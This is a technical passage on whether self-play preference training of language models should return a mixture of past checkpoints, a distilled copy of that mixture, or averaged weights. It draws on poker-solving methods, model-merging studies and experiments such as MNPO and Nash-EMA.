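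In Liu and colleagues' 42-round runs, only seven checkpoints answered any given instruction. To build an opponent from all 42, each checkpoint would also have to answer the 50,000 instructions it had not answered. This would double the sampling, since each round already produces 50,000 answers. At 200 tokens per answer and 4 bytes per token, the 2.5 million saved answers would take up about 2 GB, compared with 126 GB for the 42 checkpoints of their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

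Cached answers help with training, but the developer still faces the same choice at the end. Fictitious play also converges on average, so its guarantee covers the mixture, not the last policy.

One recent method appears to put a population of past models to work as opponents. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a different group from the authors of SPPO, describe training as a game among n players. In the version that they call time-dependent MNPO, the opponents are recent checkpoints. Yet these checkpoints never write an answer. In each round, the current policy writes both responses of every pair and a judge picks the winner. The past checkpoints only score the two responses, and the loss trains the new policy π towards

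ln[π(winner)/π(loser)] = λ₀ ln[πₜ(winner)/πₜ(loser)] + λ₁ ln[πₜ₋₁(winner)/πₜ₋₁(loser)] + … + a fixed margin,

where the λs are weights that the researchers choose. The sum on the right contains averaged log-probabilities, so it describes a geometric mixture of the checkpoints. The new policy starts from that geometric mixture and moves towards the winning responses.

MNPO therefore needs scoring, the compute-heavy operation, and cannot use cached answers. Its published code, *MNPO Training Pipeline*, limits the load by computing the log-probabilities in a separate step before each round of training, using earlier checkpoints whose locations the user supplies. Each round brings new responses, so the old checkpoints have to stay on disk. This is easy for three rounds with a 9-billion-parameter model, but the work grows with the square of the number of rounds if every past checkpoint takes part.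 Over 42 rounds, scoring would take 903 passes over a round's data instead of 42.

Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds with different numbers of players and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Players | Past policies in the loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 53.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 54.34 |
| 3 | 2 | 57.27 |
| 4 | 3 | 57.42 |

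Most of the gain comes with the third player. Three rounds allow at most four players, because only three policies exist when the last round begins. The comparison does not show that more opponents protect against intransitive preferences, because the training judge was a reward model, which cannot produce cyclic preferences. The versions with more players also have more history weights tuned by grid search, which may explain part of the gain.

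Using past checkpoints in this role would not stop a cycle either. Suppose an exact update in the three-response game starts from an equally weighted geometric mixture of the last two policies and uses win rates against the current policy. For small steps near the equilibrium, the policy still spirals outwards, though it moves out only about a fifth as far per lap as it does under multiplicative weights.

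A second version of MNPO trains a population of n networks and returns the final version of each. Each network generates its own pairs of responses and learns from its own judge's verdicts, so training takes n times as much computation. For the single-judge version, Wu, Huang and colleagues cite Freund and Schapire's work for convergence "on average", but the algorithm returns the policy from the last round.

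## Training one network to copy the mixture

A developer who serves the mixture must keep every checkpoint available for as long as the service runs. Alternatively, the developer can use the checkpoints once to generate training data, then train a single network to imitate the mixture. This is a form of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of others. The copy needs no more memory than a single model, and it scores a response in one pass instead of 42. But it only approximates the mixture, so the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the copy's accuracy.

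### Collecting responses and fitting the copy

For each prompt, the developer draws a checkpoint at random and lets it write the whole response. The developer then trains a new network on these responses by maximum likelihood, adjusting its weights to maximize the average log-probability of the responses. The new network can start from the same weights as the self-play run. Training it requires no judge and no probabilities from the checkpoints.

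Much of the data for training the network already exists. In round t of self-play, πₜ writes the answers that the judge compares, so the answers saved from T rounds come from the same T policies that the theorem averages. The 42-round runs of Liu and colleagues produced 2.1 million answers, which take up much less space than the checkpoints.

The developer should keep the losing answers too. A network trained only on the winners would learn a different policy, one that favors what the judge preferred in each round, and the theorem does not cover that policy. Even with the losing answers included, reuse leaves the network to infer from other instructions how 35 of the 42 checkpoints would have answered a given instruction, because only seven of them answered it.

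Maximum likelihood is suitable because of an identity. If q is the new network's policy, its average loss on responses from the mixture π̄ is

−(average of ln q(y) for y from π̄) = entropy of π̄ + KL(π̄ ‖ q).

The entropy does not depend on q, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is zero when q equals π̄. With enough capacity and data, the best network therefore matches the mixture.

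The network also learns the changing weights from the previous section without anyone computing them. Among the training responses that begin with a given text, each checkpoint's share is proportional to its probability of writing that text. In the example where one model always writes AA and the other BB, half of the responses start with A, and all of those continue with A, so a network that fits the data will never write AB.

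### Copying everything or copying one checkpoint

Many recent distillation methods minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(q ‖ π̄), called the reverse KL. Training samples responses from the new network and lowers the probability of those that are too unlikely under the mixture. Both divergences are zero only when the network matches the mixture exactly, so the choice between them matters only if the network cannot do this or training stops early.

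The network from the previous section has a single weight w and gives three responses the scores −w, 0 and w. If one checkpoint has w = 6 and another has w = −6, their mixture writes the first and third responses about 49.9 percent of the time each and the second 0.25 percent of the time. Training a copy of this mixture by maximum likelihood gives w = 0, so the copy writes each response a third of the time, including the second, which neither checkpoint favours. Minimising the reverse KL instead gives a w of about 5.2 or −5.2, and the copy writes a single response 99.4 percent of the time.

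The reverse KL is small even if the network copies only one checkpoint. The mixture gives every response at least 1/K of the probability that any one of its K checkpoints gives it, so the reverse KL from a checkpoint to the mixture is at most ln K. For 42 checkpoints that is 3.7 nats, or 0.019 nats per token over 200 tokens. The developer could therefore mistake a copy of one checkpoint for a copy of the mixture.

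Training on the network's own samples may not correct this either. If the checkpoints write clearly different responses and the network already writes like one of them, the mixture's probability for each sampled response is 1/K of the network's. Every response then gets the same score, so the scores do not move the network towards the other checkpoints. Comparing full next-token probabilities helps where the checkpoints diverge at a particular token, but computing the mixture's probabilities requires running every checkpoint.

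### How good the copy must be

The total variation distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the copy's distance from the mixture is δ, it moves a share δ of the probability from some responses to others. A rival's win rate against any response lies between 0 and 1, so the move changes the rival's overall win rate by at most δ. Therefore

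excess win rate of the copy ≤ excess win rate of the mixture + δ.

Nobody can add up the differences over all possible responses, but Pinsker's inequality bounds them through the KL divergence:

δ ≤ √(KL/2).

A divergence of 0.02 nats per response can change the win rate by at most 0.1. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so a 200-token response reaches 0.02 nats with an average of 0.0001 nats per token. Halving the limit on the change in win rate requires a quarter of the divergence.

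This is a worst case. To shift the win rate by the full 0.1, a rival must always beat the responses that the copy writes too often and always lose to those the copy writes too rarely. If the rival's win rate varies only between 40 and 60 percent across responses, the same copy shifts it by at most 0.02. In the three-response game, a copy that writes each response a third of the time is 0.061 from the equilibrium but has an excess win rate of only 0.033. A language model's copying errors may also be mostly changes in wording that hardly affect the judge's decisions.

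The worst case still matters when choosing between the copy and the last checkpoint. Going by the AlpacaEval figures, cycling lowers the average excess win rate by at most 0.085, so a guarantee that allows a copying error of 0.1 cannot show that the copy is better than the last checkpoint.

When a model with d adjustable parameters can represent the true distribution, a textbook approximation says that maximum likelihood on n independent samples leaves an average divergence of about d/(2n). With 2.1 million responses, a model could have only 84,000 parameters and still reach 0.02 nats, whereas an adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at the ratio used earlier has about 12 million. The approximation is probably too pessimistic for a network that starts close to the distribution it has to copy, but 0.02 nats is still hard to reach.

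The training loss does not show how close the copy is to the mixture, because the loss also includes the mixture's unknown entropy. To measure the divergence, the developer can draw 2,000 new responses from the mixture, score each with all 42 checkpoints and the copy, and average the mixture's log-probability minus the copy's. This takes 84,000 passes through the checkpoints and 2,000 through the copy. If the divergence is near 0.02 nats, the standard error is about 0.005.

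A network that accurately copies the mixture also copies its faults. If one checkpoint in 42 gives dangerous answers, about one training response in 42 comes from that checkpoint. The developer can delete its responses before training, which is easier than removing the behaviour afterwards.

### What poker programs learned about copying an average

Researchers who build poker programs have trained networks to copy an average policy since at least 2016. Poker players hide their cards, so a good player has to randomise, and with the standard methods for finding an equilibrium, only the average policy converges. The mixture is equivalent to a player who draws one past strategy before the game and keeps it until the end. Researchers measure exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win, in money rather than win rates.

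*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP), which gives each agent two networks. One learns a best reply to the other agents' past behaviour. The other learns by maximum likelihood to imitate the agent's past best replies, and so represents their average. The agents sample whole games, because averaging the strategies separately at each decision would go wrong in the same way as equal next-token mixing.

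In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which exact fictitious play needs about 1,000 rounds to reach. The agents stored their past play by reservoir sampling, which gives every past move the same chance of staying in a limited memory. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves instead, training diverged. This is a reason to train a language model that copies the mixture on answers from every round, since the latest rounds may cover only part of a cycle.

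They also attached an averaging network to DQN, a common reinforcement learning method that learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value. The average of DQN's play did not approach an equilibrium either. Copying the average of a training run therefore helps only if that average is good, which is uncertain for language models trained with large and inexact steps.

In limit hold'em, the average network lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand to SmooCT, one of the best programs of 2014. A version that always took the average network's most probable action lost about 20. Lowering a copy's sampling temperature could likewise improve its results against fixed opponents. But where preferences cycle, as in the three-response game, a copy that always writes the same response is easy to beat.

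*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) replaced fictitious play with a method that tracks the regret of each action at each decision. The program, Deep CFR, trains a network in every round to predict these regrets. After the last round it trains a separate network on up to 40 million stored decisions per player, each with the action probabilities the program used at the time. In flop hold'em, a shortened version of limit hold'em with over a billion distinguishable situations, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game with a network of only 98,948 parameters, compared with 47 thousandths for NFSP. A limit hold'em player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per game.

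That figure combines the errors of the regret networks with those of the final copy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) separated the two. Its program, SD-CFR, omits the final copy, the average-strategy network. Instead, it keeps the regret network from every round and draws one per game, which reproduces the average strategy exactly if the regret networks are accurate. Both programs used the same regret networks in the experiments, so any difference between their strategies came from the copy.

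The table shows these differences for a larger variant of flop hold'em after 180 rounds. Steinberger reports the summed absolute differences between the two programs' action probabilities, and half of each sum is the total variation distance.

| Player actions before the decision | Summed difference | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
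| 3 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

The copy is nearly exact at the start of a game and much less accurate at decisions that few games reach. These errors affected play, as SD-CFR was less exploitable than Deep CFR in Leduc hold'em and beat it in direct matches in the larger game. The two methods performed more similarly in a Leduc variant with more cards and bets, perhaps because small errors in the probabilities reveal less about a player's hand there. A response of 200 tokens contains far more decisions than a poker game, and almost every long text is new to the network. But the checkpoints' next-token probabilities may differ less than poker strategies do.

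For language models, the data for training a copy takes less space than the saved networks, but the reverse was true in Steinberger's poker experiments. There, the saved networks took up 120 MB, while the data for training each copy took about 25 GB of memory, so skipping the copy reduced both storage and error. An 8-billion-parameter checkpoint is about 40,000 times larger than one of these poker networks, and its saved answers are tiny in comparison. Storing only some of the networks was not a good compromise in Leduc hold'em, where progress stalled and oscillated with a random sample of up to 1,000.

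*DREAM* (2020), a later paper on learning poker, describes the extra disk space needed to remove the copying error as a minor drawback. But *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) again trains an average-strategy network from a reservoir of past play.

### Merging language models into one

Developers of language models now often distil several models into one, but for a different purpose. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) first train a separate specialist model for each of mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. A single student model then answers prompts from all three areas. For each prompt, the specialist in that area scores every token of the student's answer, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student and that specialist. The method was used to train MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters.

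They compared this with maximum-likelihood training, meaning supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers. On a scale where 0 is the model before specialisation and 1 is the specialists' level, fine-tuning scored 0.824 and their own method 0.937. Fine-tuning did worst on software engineering, where it recovered 65 percent of the specialist's gain. They attribute this to exposure bias, meaning that the student learns from text the specialists wrote but must then continue its own text, including its mistakes. The evidence against maximum likelihood is mixed, though. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a later finding that well-tuned distillation on the teachers' own answers does as well.

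The student began at a reverse KL of about 0.04 nats per token from its specialists, which were all trained from the same starting model as the student. That is 400 times the 0.0001 in the worst-case calculation. The distance fell during training, but a copy that performs well on benchmarks may still be far outside the range where the bound is useful. When a larger, unrelated model replaced the mathematics specialist, the starting distance rose to about 0.19. The student's answers then became less varied, and its mathematics scores fell. Checkpoints from one self-play run share an origin, so they should be easier to copy than unrelated models.

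Their method would not produce the mixture, because it sends each prompt to only one teacher. Sending each prompt to a randomly chosen checkpoint would not fix this. The reverse KL uses the logarithm of the teacher's probabilities, so minimising its average over checkpoints leads to the geometric mixture. Suppose one model writes A at each token with probability 0.99 and otherwise writes B, while another does the reverse. For two-token answers, their geometric mixture writes AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each, whereas the ordinary mixture writes AB and BA about 1% of the time each. Maximum likelihood on answers from randomly chosen checkpoints does lead to the ordinary mixture, because its loss averages over the answers.

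Other recent systems also assign teachers by subject. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each, including specialists for human preference and safety. Only one model at a time occupies the GPUs, and the system swaps the others in from ordinary memory. A developer could store the checkpoints of a self-play run the same way while collecting responses from them. The training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from NVIDIA, comes closer to copying past policies, since an earlier checkpoint of the student serves as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that this keeps the student from losing what it already knows.

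*Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. In one version, all earlier checkpoints contribute equally to the rejected answers, so these answers are samples from the mixture. Training moves the network away from them instead of teaching it to copy them, and the algorithm returns the last policy.

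*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns an average of written strategies instead of network weights. Language-model agents play 13 games and negotiations over four rounds. In each round, an agent writes a strategy to counter a summary of its opponents' past strategies. At the end, a model summarises each agent's history into one strategy. The average payoff against the other methods was 0.533, compared with 0.491 for a version that used only the latest strategies. The worst payoff against an adapting attacker was 0.421, compared with 0.374. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the final summary, because the simpler version also trained against different opponents. An agent following the summary also may not play like the mixture of the strategies it summarises.

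The repeated prisoner's dilemma was an exception, with the latest strategy scoring 0.899 and the summary only 0.500. Shen and colleagues explain that defection is always the better reply in this game, so the latest strategy quickly settles on it, while the average still includes earlier play. A copied mixture has the same disadvantage on prompts where the run has already converged to a Condorcet winner, because it still gives some probability to the poorer answers of early rounds.

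No published work appears to have trained a language model to copy the mixture of its own self-play run in a preference game. Doing so would require only the saved answers from one long run and a supervised fine-tuning pass over them. To test the copy, researchers could train one new opponent against it and another against the last checkpoint, with the same judge and amount of training, and compare how often each opponent wins.

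## Why averaging the weights gives a different policy

A distilled copy needs its own training run, whereas averaging the weights takes very little computation. During self-play, the developer keeps one extra set of weights and updates it after each round to the mean of all the checkpoints so far. The final mean is an ordinary network that needs no more memory than a single checkpoint. However, a network's probabilities are not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged network's policy is generally not the mixture that the convergence theorem covers.

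### Averaging a table of scores

In the simplest case, a policy's weights are a table with one score, or logit, for each response. Each logit is the response's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all responses. Averaging two such tables therefore averages the log-probabilities, up to a constant, and softmax rescales the result into the geometric mixture of the two policies.

Suppose one checkpoint writes three responses with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and another with probabilities (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). Their arithmetic mixture is (0.455, 0.09, 0.455). For the geometric mixture, the first and third responses each get √(0.90 × 0.01) = 0.095 and the second gets 0.09, which normalize to about (0.34, 0.32, 0.34). The averaged network therefore writes the second response about a third of the time, although each checkpoint writes it only 9 percent of the time. The geometric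 mean is low where the checkpoints disagree, so normalizing raises the probability of responses on which they agree.

Whether this helps depends on the game. If the three responses are a, b and c from the three-response game, the mixture has an excess win rate of 0.10 and the averaged table has 0.03, because b is useful there. If the two outer responses tie with each other and always beat the middle one, the mixture has an excess win rate of 0.045 and the averaged table has 0.16.

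The geometric mixture's KL divergence from any given policy, such as an equilibrium, is never larger than the average of the checkpoints' divergences from that policy. But multiplicative weights can push the checkpoints ever farther from the equilibrium, so this bound does not usefully limit the excess win rate.

### What a whole run averages to

For multiplicative weights, the logit of response y in round t is its starting value plus η times the sum of its win rates so far:

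ln πₜ(y) = ln π₁(y) + η [P(y beats π₁) + … + P(y beats πₜ₋₁)] + a constant.

Now average this over the rounds 1 to T. The win rate against πₛ appears in the logits of all T − s later policies, so its coefficient in the average is η(T − s)/T. These fractions add up to (T − 1)/2. Pulling that sum out gives

π_avg(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(η (T − 1)/2 × P(y beats π̃)),

where π̃ is a mixture of the past policies in which πₛ has weight 2(T − s)/(T(T − 1)).

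The averaged table is thus a softened best response to π̃. It starts from π₁ and shifts probability towards the responses that beat π̃, instead of putting all of it on the single best one. The last policy has the same form, but its shift is about twice as strong and its opponent is the uniform mixture. π̃ gives the most weight to early rounds. In a run of 42 rounds, the starting model has a weight of 4.8 percent, round 41 has 0.1 percent and round 42 has none.

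The regret bound limits how well any reply can do against the mixture, but not how badly that reply can lose. The policy with averaged weights is a reply to a mixture, so the bound does not limit its losses. The table shows the excess win rates for three runs of the three-response game.

| Run | Mixture | Averaged logits | Last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lap of 34 policies from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), step size 1 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.22 |
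| Three policies from the same start, step size 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The invented eleven-round run, with each policy nearly certain | 0.00 | 0.08 | at least 0.30 |

Averaging the logits over the full lap works well, giving the policy (0.405, 0.253, 0.342). The logits circle too, and the centre of their path is close to the equilibrium. It is not exactly there because a logarithm falls further when a probability dips than it rises when the probability climbs by the same amount. The share of b varies most relative to its size, so b ends up too rare. On a closed orbit, the mixture over a full lap matches the equilibrium exactly, but the averaged logits have an error that depends on the size of the orbit and that more laps do not remove.

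With a step size of 1,000, π̃ is about (0.13, 0.33, 0.53). Response c does best against π̃, 7 percentage points ahead of response a. At this step size, that lead is enough to make the averaged table always write c, which loses to a 80 percent of the time.

In the last run, each policy gives its favoured response all but two millionths of the probability and splits the rest equally between the other two. The averaged table is (0.44, 0.12, 0.44), and b's probability gets closer to zero as the checkpoints put more probability on their favoured responses. The mixture does not have this problem, since it depends only on how often each response appears.

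### From responses to tokens

A language model computes scores for the next token, not for whole responses. Averaging tables of next-token scores mixes the policies geometrically at each token, which gives a different policy from mixing them geometrically over whole responses.

Suppose two models both begin with A or B equally often, and both always write D after B. After A, one writes C with probability 0.99 and otherwise D, while the other writes C with probability 0.01 and otherwise D. The geometric mixture of their distributions over whole responses starts with A only 17 percent of the time, because the models disagree about what follows A. Averaging their scores token by token keeps A at 50 percent, because the models agree on the first token.

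Munos and colleagues ran into this problem with the geometric mixture they use as a training opponent. Picking one of the two models at random does not produce samples from the mixture, and computing its normalising constant would require a sum over all possible responses. They therefore mix the scores token by token and leave the difference between the two policies to future work. The derivation above, with its softened best response, uses one score for each whole response, so for a language model it is an idealisation even before considering the effect of the network's layers.

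### Two identical networks that average to zero

In a network with hidden layers, averaging can destroy a policy that all the checkpoints share. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, a common building block of neural networks. A small network can compute f(x) = x with two hidden units:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

The first unit has input weight 1 and output weight 1, and the second has input weight −1 and output weight −1. Swapping the two units gives a second network with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), which computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights makes every input and output weight zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

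Suppose f(x) is the logit for writing one of two possible answers. When x = 3, both networks write that answer 95 percent of the time, and so does their mixture. The averaged network writes it half the time, whatever x is.

A layer with n units has n! such orderings, all of which compute the same function. Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between two networks exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) compares the loss at each position on the line with a weighted average of the endpoint losses, while *BUMP* (2026) uses the plain average for two networks with similar losses. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the barrier between two permuted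 versions of one trained network tends to be high.

Reordering the units of one network to match the other often lowers the barrier between separately trained networks, and may be unnecessary for sufficiently wide ones, but it does not always work. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) constructs two small networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, that classify their data perfectly although no reordering removes the barrier between them. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in some networks with several layers, the error on the line between two solutions can be unbounded. It suggests that such cases are rare in practice because ordinary training reaches only a small part of the possible solutions.

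### The second-order argument

Weight averaging is accurate when the checkpoints lie close together. A version of the small network with a single adjustable weight shows why. Give the first unit input and output weight u and the second unit input and output weight −u. The network then computes

f(x) = u² x.

Two checkpoints with weights m + d and m − d have an average output of (m² + d²)x. The network with the average weight m computes m²x, so averaging the weights gives an error of d²x. With m = 1 and d = 0.1, the checkpoints' outputs are 1.21x and 0.81x, which differ by 0.40x, but the error is only 0.01x. For the swapped networks, m = 0 and d = 1, so the average output is x but the network with the average weight outputs 0.

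The same holds for any smooth network. Let w̄ be the mean of the checkpoints' weights and Δᵢ the deviation of checkpoint i from it. Expanding the output f around w̄ gives

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w̄) + ∇f · Δᵢ + ½ Δᵢ · H Δᵢ,

where ∇f is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. The deviations add up to zero, so the gradient term vanishes from the average. What remains is of second order in the spread, while the checkpoints differ from one another to first order. Halving the spread halves the differences between the checkpoints but cuts the error to a quarter.

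In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) use this argument for stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the networks that training visits at a constant or cyclical learning rate. They tested the approximation on an image classifier with 100 classes. The averaged network's class probabilities differed by 0.079 in norm from those of the ensemble, which averages the separate networks' probabilities. That is 63 percent of the typical difference between two consecutive networks, 0.126. The averaged network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.26 percent of images, while consecutive networks agreed on at most 87.33 percent. The approximation was useful, but its error was not negligible.

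For language models the argument has a further gap, because the averaged network can match the mixture of checkpoints at each token without matching it over a whole response. Suppose an answer consists of 200 choices between A and B, and one checkpoint picks A 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Averaging the logits gives 50 percent, which is exactly the average of the two probabilities. But the mixture uses one checkpoint for the whole answer, so its answers contain about 110 As or about 90, while the averaged network's contain about 100. Between 96 and 104 As appear in 48 percent of the averaged network's answers and in 20 percent of the mixture's.

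The checkpoints in this example differ by 0.02 nats per token, but that adds up to 4 nats over the answer. Weight averaging reproduces the mixture of whole responses only if the checkpoints differ by much less than a nat over a response. When they are close per token but not per response, weight averaging instead reproduces the policy that mixes their next-token probabilities equally, and the guarantee can fail for that policy.

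### Why fine-tuned models usually average well

Despite the swapped-units example, averaging works for many fine-tuned networks. *Model soups* (2022) averages models fine-tuned separately from one pre-trained network, relying on an earlier finding that such models lie in the same basin of the loss. Their hidden units keep the roles they acquired in pre-training, so the units match across models without reordering. Fine-tuning also moves the weights only a little. The paper still adds models one at a time and keeps only those that improve held-out accuracy, because a model can end up in another basin, for example when the learning rate is high.

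*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) averaged the weights of separately pre-trained language models, and the merged model scored close to random on benchmarks. After further pre-training, it did slightly better than ensembles, but the paper chose distillation over merging for the best performance.

The evidence closest to self-play comes from *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), which used reinforcement learning to train several policies from one fine-tuned Gemma 7B model, with a reward model as the judge. The runs differed only in the order of the prompts. The policies' full weights pointed in almost the same direction, but their updates (the differences from the starting weights) were about 90 degrees apart. Earlier work had found angles between 40 and 80 degrees for supervised fine-tuning. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning spreads the updates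 more because each policy learns from text it generated itself.

Plain averaging shortens such updates. The mean of M perpendicular updates of equal length is 1/√M as long as each of them, or about 71 percent as long when there are two. This pulls the averaged policy back towards the starting model. In the experiments, plain averaging mainly lowered the KL divergence from that model and did less to raise the reward. Ramé and colleagues therefore also used spherical interpolation, which keeps the updates at full length, and the merged network earned a higher reward than either of the two policies.

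That success also proves that the merged network was not the mixture, because a mixture's expected reward is the average of its members' rewards and cannot exceed that of the better one. The same reasoning applies to an experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, who trained an image classifier at a fixed learning rate and averaged its weights over epochs 140 to 300. The individual networks were about 65 percent accurate, while the network with the averaged weights was 81.7 percent accurate. Picking one of the individual networks at random for each image would have been about 65 percent accurate.

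The theory in WARP assumes that the model's predictions are linear in the weights near the starting point, and concludes that the averaged network behaves like an average of the two policies' probabilities. If the logits are linear instead, the averaged network gives a geometric mixture of the two policies at each token, which matches the average of their probabilities only to first order.

*Rewarded soups* (2023) interpolates between the weights of policies fine-tuned for different rewards, and sometimes finds better trade-offs than training one policy on a weighted sum of the rewards. It speculates that averaging the weights produces a compromise between the policies and reduces variance. The Nash theorem covers the average policy, and neither benefit implies that averaging the weights produces that policy. A compromise between two answers may be better than both, or it may lose to both.

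### Averages along a single run

Developers of language models now routinely average checkpoints from one run, which are closer together than the endpoints of separate runs. Au and Block (2026) wrote in *Training for the Model You Return* that many language-model pipelines return an averaged model instead of the final one.

The averaging windows tend to be short. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, taken 25 optimiser steps apart, with more weight on the recent ones. The average was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, and the report attributes the fact that merging does little harm to how close together the checkpoints lie. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) likewise found its best merges in the final phase of training, when the learning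 rate was falling. A uniform average of all 13 checkpoints from that phase ranked first overall, though the gains were small and mainly in German.

Averaging weights over a longer window can make the model worse. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared several averages of late checkpoints with the final weights. Relative to the final weights, an exponential average over 16 checkpoints, taken every 16 steps, improved the loss by 0.0011 bits per byte, while a uniform average over 32 checkpoints at the same spacing worsened it by 0.0008. Both effects are small, but the second matters here because the average in the Nash theorem is also uniform and covers the entire run.

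The usual explanation is that the average lags behind training. At each step, an exponential moving average (EMA) keeps most of the old average and adds a little of the new weights. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) explains that this smooths the noise of fine-tuning, but that old weights also hold the average back while the model is still improving. It proposes a correction that removes this bias. The correction makes sense for a loss that training keeps lowering, but in a game it would remove the old policies that the mixture needs to balance the latest one.

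### When the checkpoints keep moving

Stochastic weight averaging rests on the idea that training noise scatters the networks around one good solution. Izmailov and colleagues use a simplified model in which the networks lie near the surface of an ellipsoid and their mean moves to its centre. They also note that the mean is not generally guaranteed to converge when the loss is not convex. But in their model the solution is fixed, and a lower learning rate reduces the networks' spread around it.

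In a game with cyclic preferences, the checkpoints move in a cycle rather than at random. Smaller steps strengthen the second-order argument for neighbouring checkpoints, but not for checkpoints spread over a whole lap, because they slow each lap without shrinking it. The relevant spread is the size of the whole lap.

A shorter window would bring the checkpoints closer together, but it would cover only part of the lap. For the first 17 policies of the 34-policy lap, the mixture's excess win rate is 0.065, compared with 0.015 for the full lap. Averaging the logits gives 0.09, compared with 0.025 for the full lap. The developer therefore needs a window long enough to cover the cycle but short enough for the network to be nearly linear across it, and such a window may not exist.

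The weights also need not return to their earlier values when the policy does. Many settings of the weights give the same policy, and training can drift among them while the policy cycles. After several cycles, the average could then mix networks that write similar answers but have weights that are far apart. Units are unlikely to swap roles suddenly within one run. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* found that one reordering of the units was enough to align two networks at every stage of their training, which would not work if the units swapped roles along the way. But that result concerns a fixed training objective, not a game in which the opponent keeps changing.

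Au and Block's method, PACE, keeps the checkpoints close together by pulling the weights towards their moving average during training. It improved fine-tuning of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In self-play, this pull would make the linear approximation more accurate. But it would also change the updates, so the policies would no longer be those that multiplicative weights produces, and the theorem about their mixture would not automatically apply.

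### A test in the preference game

Munos and colleagues tried weight averaging in the preference game. Their algorithm, Nash-EMA-PG, is a policy-gradient method, so it raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. The current policy generates one response, a network whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights generates the other, and a preference model compares them. The averaged network stands in for the mixture of past opponents in fictitious play.

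The paper acknowledges that, because a network is not linear in its weights, averaging them gives "no guarantee that this policy is the mixture of the corresponding past policies". It cites earlier work in deep learning as a reason to expect a reasonable first-order approximation to that mixture.

The researchers fine-tuned T5X-L, a language model, to summarise texts from the TL;DR dataset. All runs started from the same supervised model and lasted 10,000 steps, with a penalty for moving away from that model. Training used a fine-tuned preference model with 3 billion parameters to compare summaries. For evaluation, the much larger PaLM 2 Large compared about 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

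The table gives win rates in percent, judged by PaLM 2, for two settings of the decay β, the share of the old average kept at each step.

| Comparison | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights against the last iterate | 48.0 | 65.9 |
| Averaged weights against plain self-play | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Last iterate against plain self-play | 44.5 | 36.2 |
| Averaged weights against the RLHF baseline | 47.7 | 51.0 |

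The averaged network clearly beat the last iterate with the slower average, but the two were tied within the margin with the faster one. It did not beat plain self-play, which returns its last policy, in either setting. The pattern was the same under the training judge when the score included the penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the averaged network scoring 62.7 percent against the last iterate for the slower average and 44.8 percent for the faster one.

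The 65.9 percent reflects the weakness of the last iterate as much as the benefit of averaging. That iterate won only 36.2 percent of its comparisons with plain self-play. Noise in the final steps would explain the gain as well as a cycle would, since averaging also reduces noise in ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison with self-play also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging at the end, because the averaged network was the opponent throughout training and so influenced what the policy learned.

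Munos and colleagues write that all the Nash-EMA models do worse than both the RLHF baseline and the better versions of Nash-MD, their main algorithm. However, the averaged network with β = 0.9995 tied with the baseline in the PaLM 2 evaluation. They suggest that averaged weights may approximate the mixture poorly in this setting.

The experiment cannot confirm that suggestion because it did not include the mixture. The moving average also differed from the average in the theorem. If it is updated at every step, 95 percent of its weight falls on the last 3,000 steps for β = 0.999 and on the last 6,000 for β = 0.9995, so most of the first 4,000 steps have little weight even with β = 0.9995.

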